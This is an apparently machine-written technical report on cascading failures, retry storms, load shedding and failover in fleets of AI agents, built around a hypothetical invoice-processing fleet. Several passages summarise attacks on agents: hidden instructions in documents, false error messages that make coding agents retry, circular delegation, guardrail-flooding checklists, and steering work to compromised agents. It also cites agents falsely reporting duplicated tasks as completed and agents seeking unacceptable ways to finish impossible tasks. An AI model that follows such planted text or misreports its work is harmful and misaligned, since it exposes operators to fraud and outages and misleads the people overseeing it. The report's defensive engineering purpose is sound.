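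Giving agents separate tasks still does not keep them separate if they can all write to the same service, such as a document store that all 20 invoice groups use. Invoice agents also meet impossible tasks, such as an invoice with no matching order. An agent that has no proper way to give up on such a task may start looking for unacceptable ways to finish it.

OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents without authority. For its most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The July outage also suggests that before operators wipe a shared service their agents have overloaded, they should keep a copy and read what the agents wrote there.

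## How moving work after a failure spreads the fault or the attack

When an agent crashes or an operator isolates it, its unfinished work usually goes to other agents. This load redistribution keeps the service running if the others have room for the extra work. If they don't, they fail too, and their work moves to other agents in turn. The work can also carry the cause of the failure, as when an invoice that crashed one agent goes to the next.

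### Motter and Lai's cascade model

Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, modelled how a single failure can overload a whole network. In their model, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic per time step along the shortest path between them. A node's load L is the number of shortest paths that pass through it, and its capacity is

C = (1 + α)L

where L is the load before any failure and α is the spare capacity. When a node fails, the traffic that passed through it takes other routes. Any node whose new load exceeds its capacity also fails, and this repeats until the remaining nodes can carry the traffic.

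In simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes where a few nodes had far more links than the rest, removing one node at random did little damage on average. Removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes shut down or cut off more than 60% of the network when every node had 20% more capacity than it normally needed (α = 0.2). Even when every node had twice the capacity it normally needed (α = 1), the largest connected part shrank by more than 20%. But in networks where every node had exactly three links, no cascade occurred even with only 5% extra capacity (α = 0.05).

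They also tested maps of real networks. In the power grid of the western United States, removing one heavily loaded node reduced the largest connected part to less than half its size, even with α at 1. Removing the nodes with the most links caused no large cascade, so counting links is not a reliable way to find the critical nodes. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) studies a version of the model in which links fail instead of nodes, and finds that overloads can appear far from the original failure. An engineer who checks only the neighbouring links would miss them.

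Traffic in the model always takes the shortest path, whereas the operator of an agent fleet chooses where displaced work goes, but the danger of uneven loads should still apply to fleets. The 1,000 invoice workers are all alike, and losing one matters little if many others share its work. Losing an orchestrator matters more because it coordinates 50 workers, and losing the main model provider matters most because it answers calls from all 1,000.

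### How many agents the invoice fleet can lose

Suppose that a fraction f of the invoice agents fails and the rest share all the work equally. Each survivor then carries 1/(1 − f) units. It can carry 1 + α, so the fleet keeps working only if

1/(1 − f) ≤ 1 + α, or f ≤ α/(1 + α)

With α = 0.25, a fleet of 1,000 agents can lose at most 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 of them, or 200 agents. If 201 fail, the other 799 have to carry about 1.252 units each, just over their capacity of 1.25. If overloaded agents stop working, the whole fleet fails. Agents that the operator has quarantined count towards the 200, since they do no work either.

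The fleet is much more fragile if each agent's work goes to only a few others, perhaps because they know the same suppliers. When one agent fails and three neighbours share its work, each neighbour's load rises to 1.33 units and all three fail too. If each neighbour then passes its load to three agents that haven't yet received extra work, those agents' loads rise to 1.44 units. Failures triple each round and reach all 1,000 agents within six rounds.

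An agent needs at least 1/α neighbours for them to absorb its work when it fails, which is four in this fleet. Four neighbours leave no margin for a second failure, because a neighbour that takes a quarter of the work of two failed agents would carry 1.5 units, more than its capacity of 1.25. If each agent has ten neighbours, an agent can take its share of the work from two failed neighbours (1.2 units) but not from three (1.3 units).

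Keeping displaced work inside a group has a similar effect. A group of 50 can lose 10 agents, but the eleventh failure brings it down. The operator can then spread the group's 50 units of work over the other 950 agents, which raises each agent's load to about 1.05 units. If all the work goes to one other group instead, its agents would have to carry 2 units each, so that group fails too and leaves a third group with the work of all three.

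Real agents usually slow down under heavy load rather than stopping at an exact limit, so some requests take too long. An orchestrator that uses a timer to detect crashes can't distinguish a slow agent from a crashed one, so it may reassign the slow agent's work and overload other agents.

The remedy is load shedding, which means refusing or postponing some work so that the rest gets done. If 300 agents fail, the remaining 700 can handle 700 × 1.25 = 875 units. The company can postpone the other 125, perhaps invoices that aren't due for two weeks, and still do 87.5% of its normal work. If it attempts all 1,000 units, it may not complete any. It could also start more agents if its model provider's rate limit allows their calls.

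Something similar may happen between companies. On 4 June 2024, the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all had outages. One suggested explanation was that people who couldn't use ChatGPT moved to the other two and overloaded them. The timing fits, but it would also fit a coincidence or a fault in something all three services used.

### How retries multiply the load

Programs often respond to a failure by trying again, which also creates extra work. Suppose that each attempt at a task fails with probability p, independently of the others, and that an agent makes up to r retries. The second attempt happens with probability p, the third with probability p², and so on. The average number of attempts per task is

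1 + p + p² + … + p^r = (1 − p^(r+1)) / (1 − p)

With three retries (r = 3), a task takes an average of 1.11 attempts when 10% of attempts fail, 1.88 when half fail, and r + 1 = 4 when all fail.

If a failed attempt takes as much capacity as a successful one, the invoice fleet can handle an average of 1.25 attempts per task. It reaches this limit at a failure rate of about 20%. Above that rate, retries overload the fleet, which makes more attempts fail and causes more retries, a cycle engineers call a retry storm.

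Retries at several layers multiply. OpenAI's Python library, for example, retries a failed call twice by default, making three attempts in total. If an agent using the library attempts each step four times, and the orchestrator gives the task to four agents in turn, one task can cause 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 calls to a provider that is already failing.

A retry budget limits retries to a share of normal traffic. With a 10% budget, a complete outage raises the load on the invoice fleet's provider to 1.1 times its normal level instead of four times. But budgets multiply across layers, so three layers with 10% each allow 1.1³ ≈ 1.33 times the normal load. That again exceeds 1.25, so it is better to let only one layer retry.

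Random delays make it less likely that many agents will retry at the same moment. If 1,000 agents lose their connection together and all retry after one second, the provider receives 1,000 requests at once. If each agent instead waits a random time of up to a minute, the provider receives about 17 requests per second. Random delays don't reduce the number of retries, so they help with a brief interruption but can't end a lasting overload.

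### Overload that outlasts its cause

A failure is metastable if it continues after its trigger has gone. Suppose a short outage makes every invoice task take four attempts. Each agent then needs 4 units of capacity but has 1.25. If new invoices keep arriving at the normal rate, the fleet stays overloaded after the outage ends. To recover, the operator has to stop the retries or cut new work below 1.25/4 ≈ 31% of its normal level.

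*Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a collection of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations and reports that retries sustained over half of them. In November 2026, Zhang and Wang published their own experiments on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. New calls arrived at 60% of the server's capacity, except during a 107-second burst at 270%. Each simulated client gave up after two minutes and sent the same call again, up to three times, waiting a random 0.25 to 3 seconds before each retry.

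Without retries, all three models the researchers tested recovered within nine minutes of the burst. With retries, none recovered in the 12 minutes they observed, and no call that arrived in this period received a complete answer. Each call led to four attempts, which raised the load from 60% to about 240% of capacity. With Qwen2.5-7B, the model they studied most closely, the server was completing work at over 95% of its capacity, but for clients that had already given up.

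Telling the server when a client leaves, so that it can cancel the work, helped a little, but no model recovered, and only 13 to 38% of the later calls got an answer. By then the queue contained about two minutes' worth of attempts, so when the server started on a retry, the client typically had less than half a second left of its two-minute limit. When that ran out, the server cancelled the work, and the client's next retry joined the back of the queue.

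With Qwen2.5-7B, 79 to 85% of the prompt text the server processed belonged to calls it later cancelled. vLLM's counter left out a third to half of all the prompt text processed, because it counts a prompt only when the first piece of the answer appears. An operator who used this counter to decide when to add servers would underestimate the load.

The size of the burst also mattered. All three models recovered from a burst at 150% of capacity despite the retries. That burst left a backlog that would take the server about 54 seconds to clear, while the burst at 270% left one of about 182 seconds, longer than the clients were willing to wait. Clients that wait longer should therefore be harder to push into this kind of failure. According to Zhang and Wang, if clients wait ten minutes, it would take a backlog of about ten minutes to cause the failure.

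### Which remedies restored the server

Zhang and Wang compared several ways to limit retries. Their retry budget refused retries beyond 10% of first attempts. They also tried coalescing, in which a retry joins the work the server is already doing for the same call instead of adding more. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. "Later calls" arrived between 2 and 12 minutes after the burst.

| Remedy | Later calls answered within two minutes | Calls from the burst answered eventually |
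|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 51–53% |
| Retry budget | 78–82% | 51–54% |
| Retry budget, with cancellation | 99% | 51–53% |
| Coalescing | 83–90% | 100% |
| Coalescing, with cancellation after 10 seconds | 89% | 100% |

The rows come from different sets of runs, so small differences mean little. The retry budget served new calls better when the server also cancelled abandoned work, but it abandoned about half the calls from the burst. Coalescing answered all of them, some late. Coalescing seems preferable for a payment agent that can't finish a task without an answer, but its late answers are of little use to an agent that needs a price within seconds.

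Cancellation can conflict with coalescing. When the server cancelled work as soon as a client disconnected, there was no work in progress for the client's retry to join, and service did not recover. Waiting ten seconds before cancelling solved this, because the retry arrived within three seconds.

The researchers also tried limiting the queue to 100 calls. Setting the limit in vLLM itself restored service quickly, but only 41% of the calls from the burst got an answer. Setting it in the software in front of vLLM restored service when that software served the newest calls first, and 93 to 94% of the burst calls got an answer. Serving calls in order of arrival did not restore service, probably because the oldest calls were closest to timing out.

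These experiments used one graphics processor, artificial prompts and one version of vLLM, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Coalescing is also harder in a large fleet, because every retry must carry the original call's identifier and reach the same server, or the servers must share a record of calls in progress. If an orchestrator gives the task to a different agent, the prompt may well change slightly, and the retry would then count as new work.

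### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. At one point it affected 130,000 electricity customers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Driverless taxis from Alphabet's Waymo stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they cross. IoT Insider reports that these requests go to human support teams. Waymo says in *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that the outage caused a spike in requests. A backlog formed, and the delayed responses added to congestion on the streets.

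The support team was in effect a shared backup for the cars' own decision-making. It may have had plenty of capacity for ordinary days, when cars need help at different times, but the blackout caused many cars to need help at once.

Such a backlog can last much longer than the failure that caused it. Suppose the invoice fleet's 1,000 agents together ask people for help 100 times an hour, and the staff can answer 125 requests an hour. The document scanner then breaks down for two hours, and requests rise to 1,000 an hour. By the time it works again, 2 × (1,000 − 125) = 1,750 requests are waiting. The staff can clear only 25 more requests an hour than arrive, so they need another 70 hours to catch up, unless the agents withdraw the requests that no longer matter.

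Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, notes that some of Waymo's robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to move certain cars first. This is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as an independent case. A first-come, first-served queue has the same weakness when some tasks can't proceed until others finish.

Waymo responded with a form of load shedding. The company told Smart Cities Dive that it had directed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves. It also planned a fleet-wide software update so that the cars would cross such intersections "more decisively". That should reduce requests, but it also removes a human check in some cases, so the driving software has to be good enough to decide without one.

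### Tasks that crash every agent they reach

Reassigning a task is particularly harmful when the task itself caused the failure. Suppose an attacker sends the company 100 invoices, each with a damaged attachment that crashes any agent that opens it. When the agents stop responding, the orchestrators give their invoices to other agents. If the orchestrators reassign each invoice up to three times, each invoice crashes four agents, for a total of 400 crashes.

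Losing 400 agents is twice what the fleet can withstand. The 600 remaining agents would each have to carry about 1.67 units, so they would fail from overload even though they never opened a harmful invoice. If each harmful invoice is reassigned only once, the invoices crash 200 agents, exactly the limit. In general, m harmful tasks that are each reassigned q times disable m(1 + q) agents.

This calculation assumes that every crash hits a different agent, that crashed agents don't restart, and that the survivors share the work of the whole fleet equally. If each agent instead restarted after five minutes, and the 400 crashes were spread evenly over an hour, only about 33 agents would be out of service at any one time. But with fast restarts and no limit on reassignments, the same invoices could pass from agent to agent forever.

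*From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) describes a related attack on cooperating agents. The attacker uses one website to ask an agent for its role in the team, and another to tell a second agent to delegate a problem back to the first. In CrewAI, the framework the researchers used, a delegation is complete only when the other agent replies. The agents therefore delegate in a circle until they reach their step limit and the run crashes. This shows that one task can bring down several agents, although in this attack no orchestrator hands the task to new ones.

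The orchestrator can stop a harmful task by moving it, after a certain number of failures, to a dead-letter queue, where it waits for inspection. The failure count has to stay with the task as it moves from agent to agent. If each of the 20 orchestrators keeps its own count and allows one reassignment, an invoice that moves through all the groups can still crash two agents in each, or 40 in total.

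The orchestrator also needs to check whether the task caused the failure. When the model provider is down, every task fails, and an orchestrator that only counts failures would set aside the company's entire workload. Comparing failures across tasks and agents helps identify the cause. A task is suspect if it fails on two agents that complete their other work, and an agent is suspect if it fails at tasks others can do. If nearly everything fails, the cause is probably a shared component.

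Another precaution is to send second attempts only to a disposable test agent. With one test agent in each group, the 100 invoices would disable at most 120 agents. The test agents could quickly become a bottleneck, because they would also receive tasks that failed for harmless reasons.

Reassigning an invoice that contains hidden instructions can give those instructions another chance to take over an agent, even if the invoice doesn't crash anything. If the invoice has a 2% chance of taking over each agent that reads it, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it takes over at least one of four agents is 1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 7.8%. An operator who quarantines an agent should therefore also hold back the documents that agent was working on, because giving them straight to a healthy agent could spread the attack.

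### Steering work towards compromised agents

An attacker who controls a few agents might disable healthy ones so that more work goes to the compromised ones. This is an inference from how reassignment works and does not describe a known attack.

If the whole fleet shares displaced work equally, the attacker gains little. With 10 compromised agents out of 1,000, the attacker handles 1% of invoices. Disabling 200 healthy agents raises this to 10/800, or 1.25%. The attacker's share can't grow by more than a factor of 1 + α unless the operator sheds work, because disabling more agents would overload the fleet.

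The attack becomes much stronger if each agent has a fixed backup. An attacker who controls the backup for the agent that pays the company's largest supplier would only need to crash the primary agent to receive all its work. The attack is also much stronger if an orchestrator gives tasks to whichever agent reports the most free capacity, because a compromised agent can always claim to be idle.

Replacing a failed reviewer is also risky. Suppose a large payment needs approval from two of three reviewing agents. An attacker who controls one of them can't approve a payment alone. But if the attacker also controls the reserve reviewer, they can gain a majority by crashing an honest reviewer so that the reserve takes its place.

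Operators can reduce these risks by choosing replacements at random, limiting how much extra work any agent may receive and measuring free capacity themselves. Random choice makes it harder for an attacker to capture a particular task, but some of the displaced work will still reach compromised agents. The limit on extra work also makes agents less likely to fail from overload.

### Attacks that multiply work

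An attacker may also overload a fleet by making its agents do far more work than a task requires. *CARI* (2026) describes how a compromised server can return a false explanation for an error, with instructions for a coding agent to repair a cache and try again. The next attempt reaches the same server and gets the same response. The attacker also specifies the number of attempts, and so controls both p and r in the retry formula.

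Some attacks cause no visible failure. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), a malicious tool leads an agent through a long chain of calls while the agent still completes its task. An alarm triggered only by failed tasks would miss this attack, but a limit on the cost of each task could catch it.

*CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an early attack on groups of agents, in which an instruction made each agent repeat itself endlessly and pass the instruction on. In groups of ten agents that shared one conversation, the attack stopped 30 to 92% of them from doing useful work, depending on the model and framework. In star-shaped groups, it stopped 92 to 98%. These rates don't measure how much extra computing the attack caused, and they are now mainly of historical interest because the experiments used models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

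More recent research has targeted guardrails, the models that check an agent's actions before it carries them out. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, placed text resembling a guardrail's own safety checklist in web pages and files. The guardrail treated this text as part of its task and produced an unnecessarily long analysis, 13 to 63 times the usual length on the eight models they tested.

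The Mobius Injection attack makes the agents themselves the source of the overload. A single piece of text causes an agent to call its own components repeatedly, which also burdens the services it uses. In tests on six agent products with 12 models, the effect grew faster than the number of poisoned agents.

The table compares the guardrail attack in working agent systems with Mobius Injection.

| Attack | What increased | Average factor | Highest factor |
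|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail for a group of agents, through a tool's output | Time per check | 10 | 106 |
| Guardrail for a group of agents, through an agent's message | Time per check | 8 | 148 |
| Guardrail for a web agent | Time per check | 28 | 131 |
| Mobius Injection, one agent | Calls | – | 51 |
| Mobius Injection, several agents | 95th-percentile response time | – | 229 |

The 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of requests finish. The headline figures for these attacks are usually the highest, and the averages for guardrails are much lower. The rows also measure different things. A factor of 229 for slow responses may include a lot of waiting in queues, so it doesn't mean the server did 229 times as much work.

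*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the factor by which an attack multiplies work is not enough to predict whether a system will fail. The outcome also depends on how much spare time or capacity the system has, whether limits cut the extra work short, whether that work builds up in queues, what the affected part shares with others, and how the system treats a late answer. For example, suppose one unit is an agent's usual load, each extra call takes as much work as a normal one, and nothing limits the calls. An invoice agent that makes 51 times its usual calls then adds 50 units to the fleet's load, and five such agents would use up all 250 units of spare capacity.

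A shared guardrail can fail with even fewer poisoned agents. In one test by Zhou and colleagues, four workers used the same guardrail, and a single poisoned document occupied it for over 12 minutes. The healthy workers waited 113 to 146 seconds, and the group completed 23% less work. An orchestrator with a one-minute timeout would count these healthy workers as crashed and reassign their tasks. If it also reassigned the poisoned document, the next worker would block the guardrail again.

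A time limit on the guardrail doesn't completely solve the problem, because the operator still has to decide whether to allow or block unchecked actions when time runs out. Zhou and colleagues tested both options with a web agent on ten shopping tasks and a limit of 30 seconds. When the system allowed unchecked actions, the agent submitted a payment that the guardrail had not reviewed. When the system blocked them, it stopped 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed only three tasks, compared with five without an attack. An operator could instead set aside the document that caused the delay, as with a task that crashes agents, and continue with the rest.

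Zhou and colleagues also warn that more capable guardrails may be more vulnerable because they follow the false checklist more faithfully, but their results are mixed. In the web test, checks by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took about seven times as long as usual, while those by the smaller GPT-4o-mini took 28 times as long.

Gu and colleagues recommend limiting the work that enters a resource-intensive stage. Limiting only the results that leave the stage comes too late. For a guardrail, this could mean giving each agent its own share of checking time, so that one poisoned document can delay only the agent that reads it. In the invoice fleet, a limit of 1.25 units per agent would reduce the extra load from five agents attacked with Mobius Injection from 250 units to 1.25.

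## How failover to a backup agent works and what it can lose

Failover switches work from a failed component to a backup. The control plane detects an apparent failure in an agent, decides that the failure is real, stops the old agent, chooses a successor, gives it the old agent's state and lets it resume the work. The control plane may later switch the work back. If the agent handles invoices, a mistake during failover can cause an invoice to be lost or paid twice.

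### Detecting a failure and deciding that it is real

Agents, or the programs that host them, usually send a short signal called a heartbeat at fixed intervals. If several heartbeats in a row fail to arrive, the orchestrator treats the agent as failed. Suppose each of the 1,000 invoice agents sends a heartbeat every ten seconds, or 8.64 million a day in total, and the network loses 1% of them at random. If the orchestrators wait for three consecutive missing heartbeats, they detect a crash within about 30 seconds and raise 8,640,000 × 0.01³ ≈ 9 false alarms a day. If they wait for six, network losses almost never cause a false alarm, but detection takes about a minute.

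Like any timer, a heartbeat can't distinguish a crashed agent from a slow one or a failed network, because the orchestrator receives nothing in all three cases. A longer silence is stronger evidence of a crash but never proves one. The host program can send heartbeats while the model works, which prevents false alarms during long calls, but these heartbeats also continue when the agent is stuck in a loop.

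*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a working gateway to several model providers that failed its health checks. In one account, the gateway tried to fetch an image from an unreachable address and could do nothing else for two minutes, including answer health checks, so the system running it kept restarting it. Elsewhere, the paper attributes the failures to a slow database query inside the health check.

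Before an orchestrator reassigns a silent agent's work, it can query a second observer on another network or look for recent actions by that agent. If all 50 agents in a group stop responding at the same time, the orchestrator's own connection is a likely cause. The right amount of caution depends on the task. A false alarm does little harm if the successor only reads an invoice again, so the company could reassign reading after 30 seconds and wait longer before it reassigns payments.

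### Agents that pass the health check and give wrong answers

A heartbeat can reveal that an agent has crashed, but not that it has a Byzantine fault, where it keeps running but behaves incorrectly. A hijacked agent can answer every health check while sending money to the attacker, so failover that relies on those checks never starts.

Two of the five failures in Pandey and Singh's *Failure Atlas* show how this happens without an attacker. In one, a gateway gave several tool calls the same index number, so the receiving program joined their contents into one unusable text. The error appeared only at the next turn and looked like a network problem. In the other, simultaneous requests overwrote a shared store of conversation histories. Nearly every failover preserved the context when five conversations ran at once, but only about 28% did with 100, because the backup model received parts of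 other conversations. The servers reported success throughout. In the invoice fleet, one supplier's bank details could end up in another supplier's history.

Pandey and Singh conclude that the most severe failures are silent, but their five cases are too few to establish that, and two came from tests of their own software. The cases do show that a successful status code is weak evidence that the answer is right.

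An operator can get a second opinion from an agent on a different model, and can also send test invoices with known results. An attacker may recognise test invoices that don't resemble real ones. Backups need the same tests, since a compromised backup still responds to health checks.

### Stopping the old agent

If the orchestrator replaces an agent that was merely slow, both agents may act on the same task. A common precaution is a lease, a temporary permission to work on the task that the agent must renew before it expires. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) explains that a lease is not enough, because a program can pause for longer than its lease lasts, for instance while it frees memory, and then carry on without detecting that the lease has expired. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes the same problem with agents, where the old worker behaves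 correctly given the information it has but has received no notice that it lost its authority.

Standard software doesn't necessarily prevent two clients from acting as leader at once. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on many machines, has a library for choosing a leader, but according to pkg.go.dev's *leaderelection* (2024), it does not guarantee that there is only one.

The operator can shut down the old agent's machine, but the network fault that blocked the heartbeats may also block the shutdown command. A fencing token works even if nobody can reach the old agent. Each time a task moves to another agent, the control plane gives the new agent a higher number, which it attaches to every action. The system that carries out the actions stores the highest number it has seen and rejects anything lower. The etcd project, which develops a database that can manage leases,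 publishes a small demonstration in which a storage program uses such tokens to reject writes from a client whose lease has expired.

### An invoice paid twice

Suppose agent A holds token 7 for a $4,000 invoice. At 10:00 it approves the invoice and then stalls. At 10:01 the orchestrator gives the invoice to agent B with token 8, and B pays it. At 10:03 A resumes and sends its own payment with token 7. The supplier would then receive $8,000, unless the payment system uses fencing and refuses A's payment because it has already received token 8.

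Now suppose A sent the payment at 10:00 and crashed before recording it. B finds the invoice still marked unpaid and pays it again. The token doesn't help, because each order carried the highest number at the time it arrived. The company needs to make payments idempotent, meaning safe to repeat. Each payment carries an idempotency key, such as the supplier's name plus the invoice number, and the payment system executes only one payment per key. When B sends the same key, the system returns the result of A's payment.

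| What happens | Fencing token alone | Shared idempotency key alone |
|---|---|---|
| A stalls, B pays, A sends the same payment | Blocks A's payment | Returns the result of B's payment |
| A pays and crashes before recording it, B pays | Allows both payments | Returns the result of A's payment |
| A stalls, B takes over and pays, A cancels B's payment | Blocks the cancellation | Allows the cancellation |

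Because each method leaves a gap, *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) combines them. Its gateway may return a recorded result to an agent with an old number, but refuses any new action from that agent. The check has to happen at the last trusted point before the action takes effect. If only the company's task database checks the number, A can still send an order to the bank.

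Fencing also fails if two parts of the control plane can each name a different agent as the current one. To prevent this, either a single authority has to issue the tokens, or several have to agree on each one. Jarmak treats a current token as a right to have the action checked in the normal way, since the token doesn't make the action correct.

### How often agents repeat an action

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services such as billing and email. When a service carried out a request but its reply was lost, the six strongest models usually checked whether the request had taken effect, and duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still on its way, the same check found nothing, and they caused a duplicate in 56% of runs (25% for GPT-6 Astra and 72% for Grok 4.7). When the network delivered a request twice,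 the duplicate rate was 74%. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

Waiting before checking works if the delay has a short, known limit. With a delay of 90 seconds, a two-minute wait avoided duplicates in 99% of runs. With delays of between 40 seconds and two hours, even a policy of waiting an hour produced the right result in only 84% of runs, which took 50 minutes on average. When idempotency keys were available for every action and software attached them automatically, 94% of runs succeeded, in an average of 1.5 minutes.

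Offering keys for every action reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because an agent sent its first attempt without a key or invented a new key for the retry. Li tested agents that retried their own requests. A successor that doesn't know the original key is probably more likely to duplicate an action, so the orchestrator should create the key together with the task and give it to every agent that works on that task.

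*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the key from selected fields of the request, so any backup that fills in those fields identically gets the same key. Its tools remember a key for 24 hours by default, so a backup that takes over an invoice after a weekend could pay it again. Keys also suit payments better than open-ended work. *Agent Mesh* (2026) points out that an agent chooses many of its actions only while it runs, which leaves developers no fixed place to attach a key.

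Even when safeguards prevent a second payment, the successor may be unable to determine whether the first one happened. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested a system for running agents by interrupting it at chosen points. With a full set of protections, none of 200 crash and replay tests repeated an action, compared with 117 of 200 for each simpler version. Xu then switched off the step that checks what the outside system has done. No actions were repeated, but the outcome remained unknown in all 100 tests where the crash came just after the action. An invoice in that state can stay unresolved indefinitely if no one investigates it.

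The full protections cut throughput to about one-seventh of the least protected version's. The study is not peer-reviewed, and it used an artificial target on one machine. A payment agent can probably tolerate the delay, but an agent that makes thousands of small edits may not be able to.

### Cold, warm and hot standby

A good backup agent has free capacity, the right permissions and no sign of the fault that stopped the agent it replaces. In Kubernetes' *KEP-4355*, candidates register when they are ready to lead and renew the registration every five minutes. Since a candidate can crash between renewals, the control plane should check that it still responds before appointing it.

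How quickly the successor can start depends on what the company prepared. The table uses assumed figures for the invoice fleet, where a new agent needs four minutes to start and load its files.

| Arrangement | Time to resume after the decision | Work lost | Cost before any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold standby: start a new agent from an hourly copy | 4 minutes | Up to an hour | Storage |
| Warm standby: a running backup gets a copy every minute | Several seconds | Up to a minute | An idle program and reserved model capacity |
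| Hot standby: a running backup gets every change immediately | About a second | The current step | A backup for each agent and constant copying |
| All agents active: the survivors share the work | Several seconds | The current step, if the agents keep their records in a shared store | Spare capacity in every agent |

An idle agent makes no model calls, so a warm standby may cost little unless the company pays for reserved capacity. A hot standby that repeated all the reasoning would double the number of model calls and could still reach different conclusions, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Copying the first agent's results is cheaper and more consistent, but it also immediately copies any mistake or poisoned memory.

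Because all its agents are active, the company has no idle backups that might not work when needed. But the invoice fleet has only enough spare capacity to cover the loss of 200 agents.

Most invoices aren't due for weeks, so cold standby would be enough for most of the agents' state, but not for the payment record. A backup agent working from hour-old notes would have to repeat an hour of work, but with an hour-old payment record it could pay invoices twice. The company could keep the payment record in a shared store that updates at every step and save everything else hourly.

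### Transferring state and switching back

The handoff state is the history, plans, memory and permissions that the successor receives. It should also list the actions the old agent started but didn't confirm, with their keys, so the successor can check those first. Missing history costs money even if nothing goes wrong, because the successor needs extra model calls to redo the work.

When the original agent is ready again, switching back immediately could interrupt a payment the backup is making. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes draining, a gradual way to retire old versions of tools that would also work here. The backup accepts no new invoices and finishes those it has, including any with an uncertain outcome. The original agent then receives the backup's latest state and token 9. If it resumed from its own old state, it would have no record of the invoices the backup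 had paid.

Switching back too early can cause another failure. On 13 January 2026, GitHub rolled back a faulty configuration that had disrupted its Copilot assistant. GitHub (2026) reports that recovery took another 35 minutes because its model supplier, OpenAI, also had degraded service. Giving the original agent a few invoices first would reveal such a problem while affecting only those invoices.

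### What agents lost in the outages of 2026

Agents also need a backup for the model they run on. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic's Claude had a major worldwide outage. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, reports that the outage affected the coding agent Claude Code and companies that call the model from their own software. It says such outages stop automated coding, data processing and the sorting of customer requests, but it doesn't measure the losses.

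On 9 April, a rate-limiting fault in GitHub's agent service delayed about 84% of requests for new agent sessions, according to GitHub (2026). Waits reached 54 minutes, compared with the usual 15 to 40 seconds, and about 22,700 workflows started late or not at all. On 22 April, a configuration change disrupted the connection to GitHub's databases. GitHub's *Disruption with Copilot chat and Copilot Coding Agent* (2026) reports that users couldn't use the cloud agent for about three hours and that agent sessions lost access to Copilot's memory. A second model provider would not have helped in either case, because the faults were in GitHub's own systems.

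Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports on user complaints about four AI apps, analyzed by the network-testing company Ookla. Days of heavy disruption rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them involving Claude. These counts probably overstate the change. A day counted if complaints exceeded ten times the app's median for the whole period, so an app that gained many users could pass the threshold more easily later.

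### Switching to another model provider

A company's backup can be a different model or another host of the same model. Thoughtworks suggests using another host because each additional model needs its own continuing tests. Switching hosts may also disrupt the agents less, but it doesn't protect them from a flaw in the model. Either backup may be down at the same time as the original. On 3 September 2026, users reported failures of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini (Lyon, 2026, *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage*).

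*ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, July 2026) tested whether a conversation survives a switch to a backup model. It used 150 artificial conversations of 7 to 11 messages. The first message stated a fact, such as a name or a date, and the last asked for it. At that point the test software simulated a failure of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and sent the request to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Five runs produced 750 failovers for each of two ways of passing on the conversation. The backup recalled the fact in 744 cases (99.2%) when the software forwarded the full history, and in none when it sent only the last message.

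The researchers work for Metriqual, a company that sells this kind of routing. They call the method that scored zero, which discards the history by design, the industry standard. But they also say that two popular gateways, LiteLLM and Portkey, send the same request to the backup, and in the usual format that request already contains the whole conversation. That score therefore doesn't measure how existing products perform.

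The 99.2% figure is more informative because it shows that one company's model can continue a conversation started with another's. But these conversations contained only about 1 to 3 kilobytes of text. An agent may have accumulated hours of tool results, too much for the backup model to read at once, as well as files and unfinished actions that the messages don't mention.

### ContinuityBench's retry storm

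Pandey and Singh also tried Google's Gemini as a backup, on a free plan with a limit of 15 requests a minute. When 100 conversations switched to it at once, the provider rejected most of the requests, and each client retried every two seconds. Together, the clients could make up to 100 × 30 = 3,000 attempts a minute, 200 times the limit. The attempts eventually used up the network connections and crashed the gateway. Even if the clients had taken turns perfectly, the provider would have needed 100/15 ≈ 6.7 minutes to serve them all.

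The researchers replaced the fixed interval with waits of about 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, each with up to a second of random delay. They call such delays necessary and sufficient to prevent the storm, but the reported runs used Anthropic as the backup, so they don't establish that the delays are sufficient under a limit of 15 requests a minute. The five waits total little more than half a minute, and a provider with that limit could serve only a small fraction of the 100 clients in that time. If the clients kept retrying every 30 seconds, they would still make 200 attempts a minute.

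A shared queue that releases 15 requests a minute would waste no attempts, but the last client would wait almost seven minutes. That limit would be far too low for the invoice fleet. If each of its 1,000 agents makes one model call a minute, the company needs a backup contract for at least 1,000 calls a minute, arranged before the main provider fails.

A gateway can also keep rejecting requests after the provider recovers. In another case from Pandey and Singh's *Failure Atlas*, a gateway counted the requests in progress for an access key but didn't subtract some that had ended in errors. The count eventually reached its limit, and the gateway rejected every new request made with that key until someone reset the counter.

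## Security lost when a backup takes over

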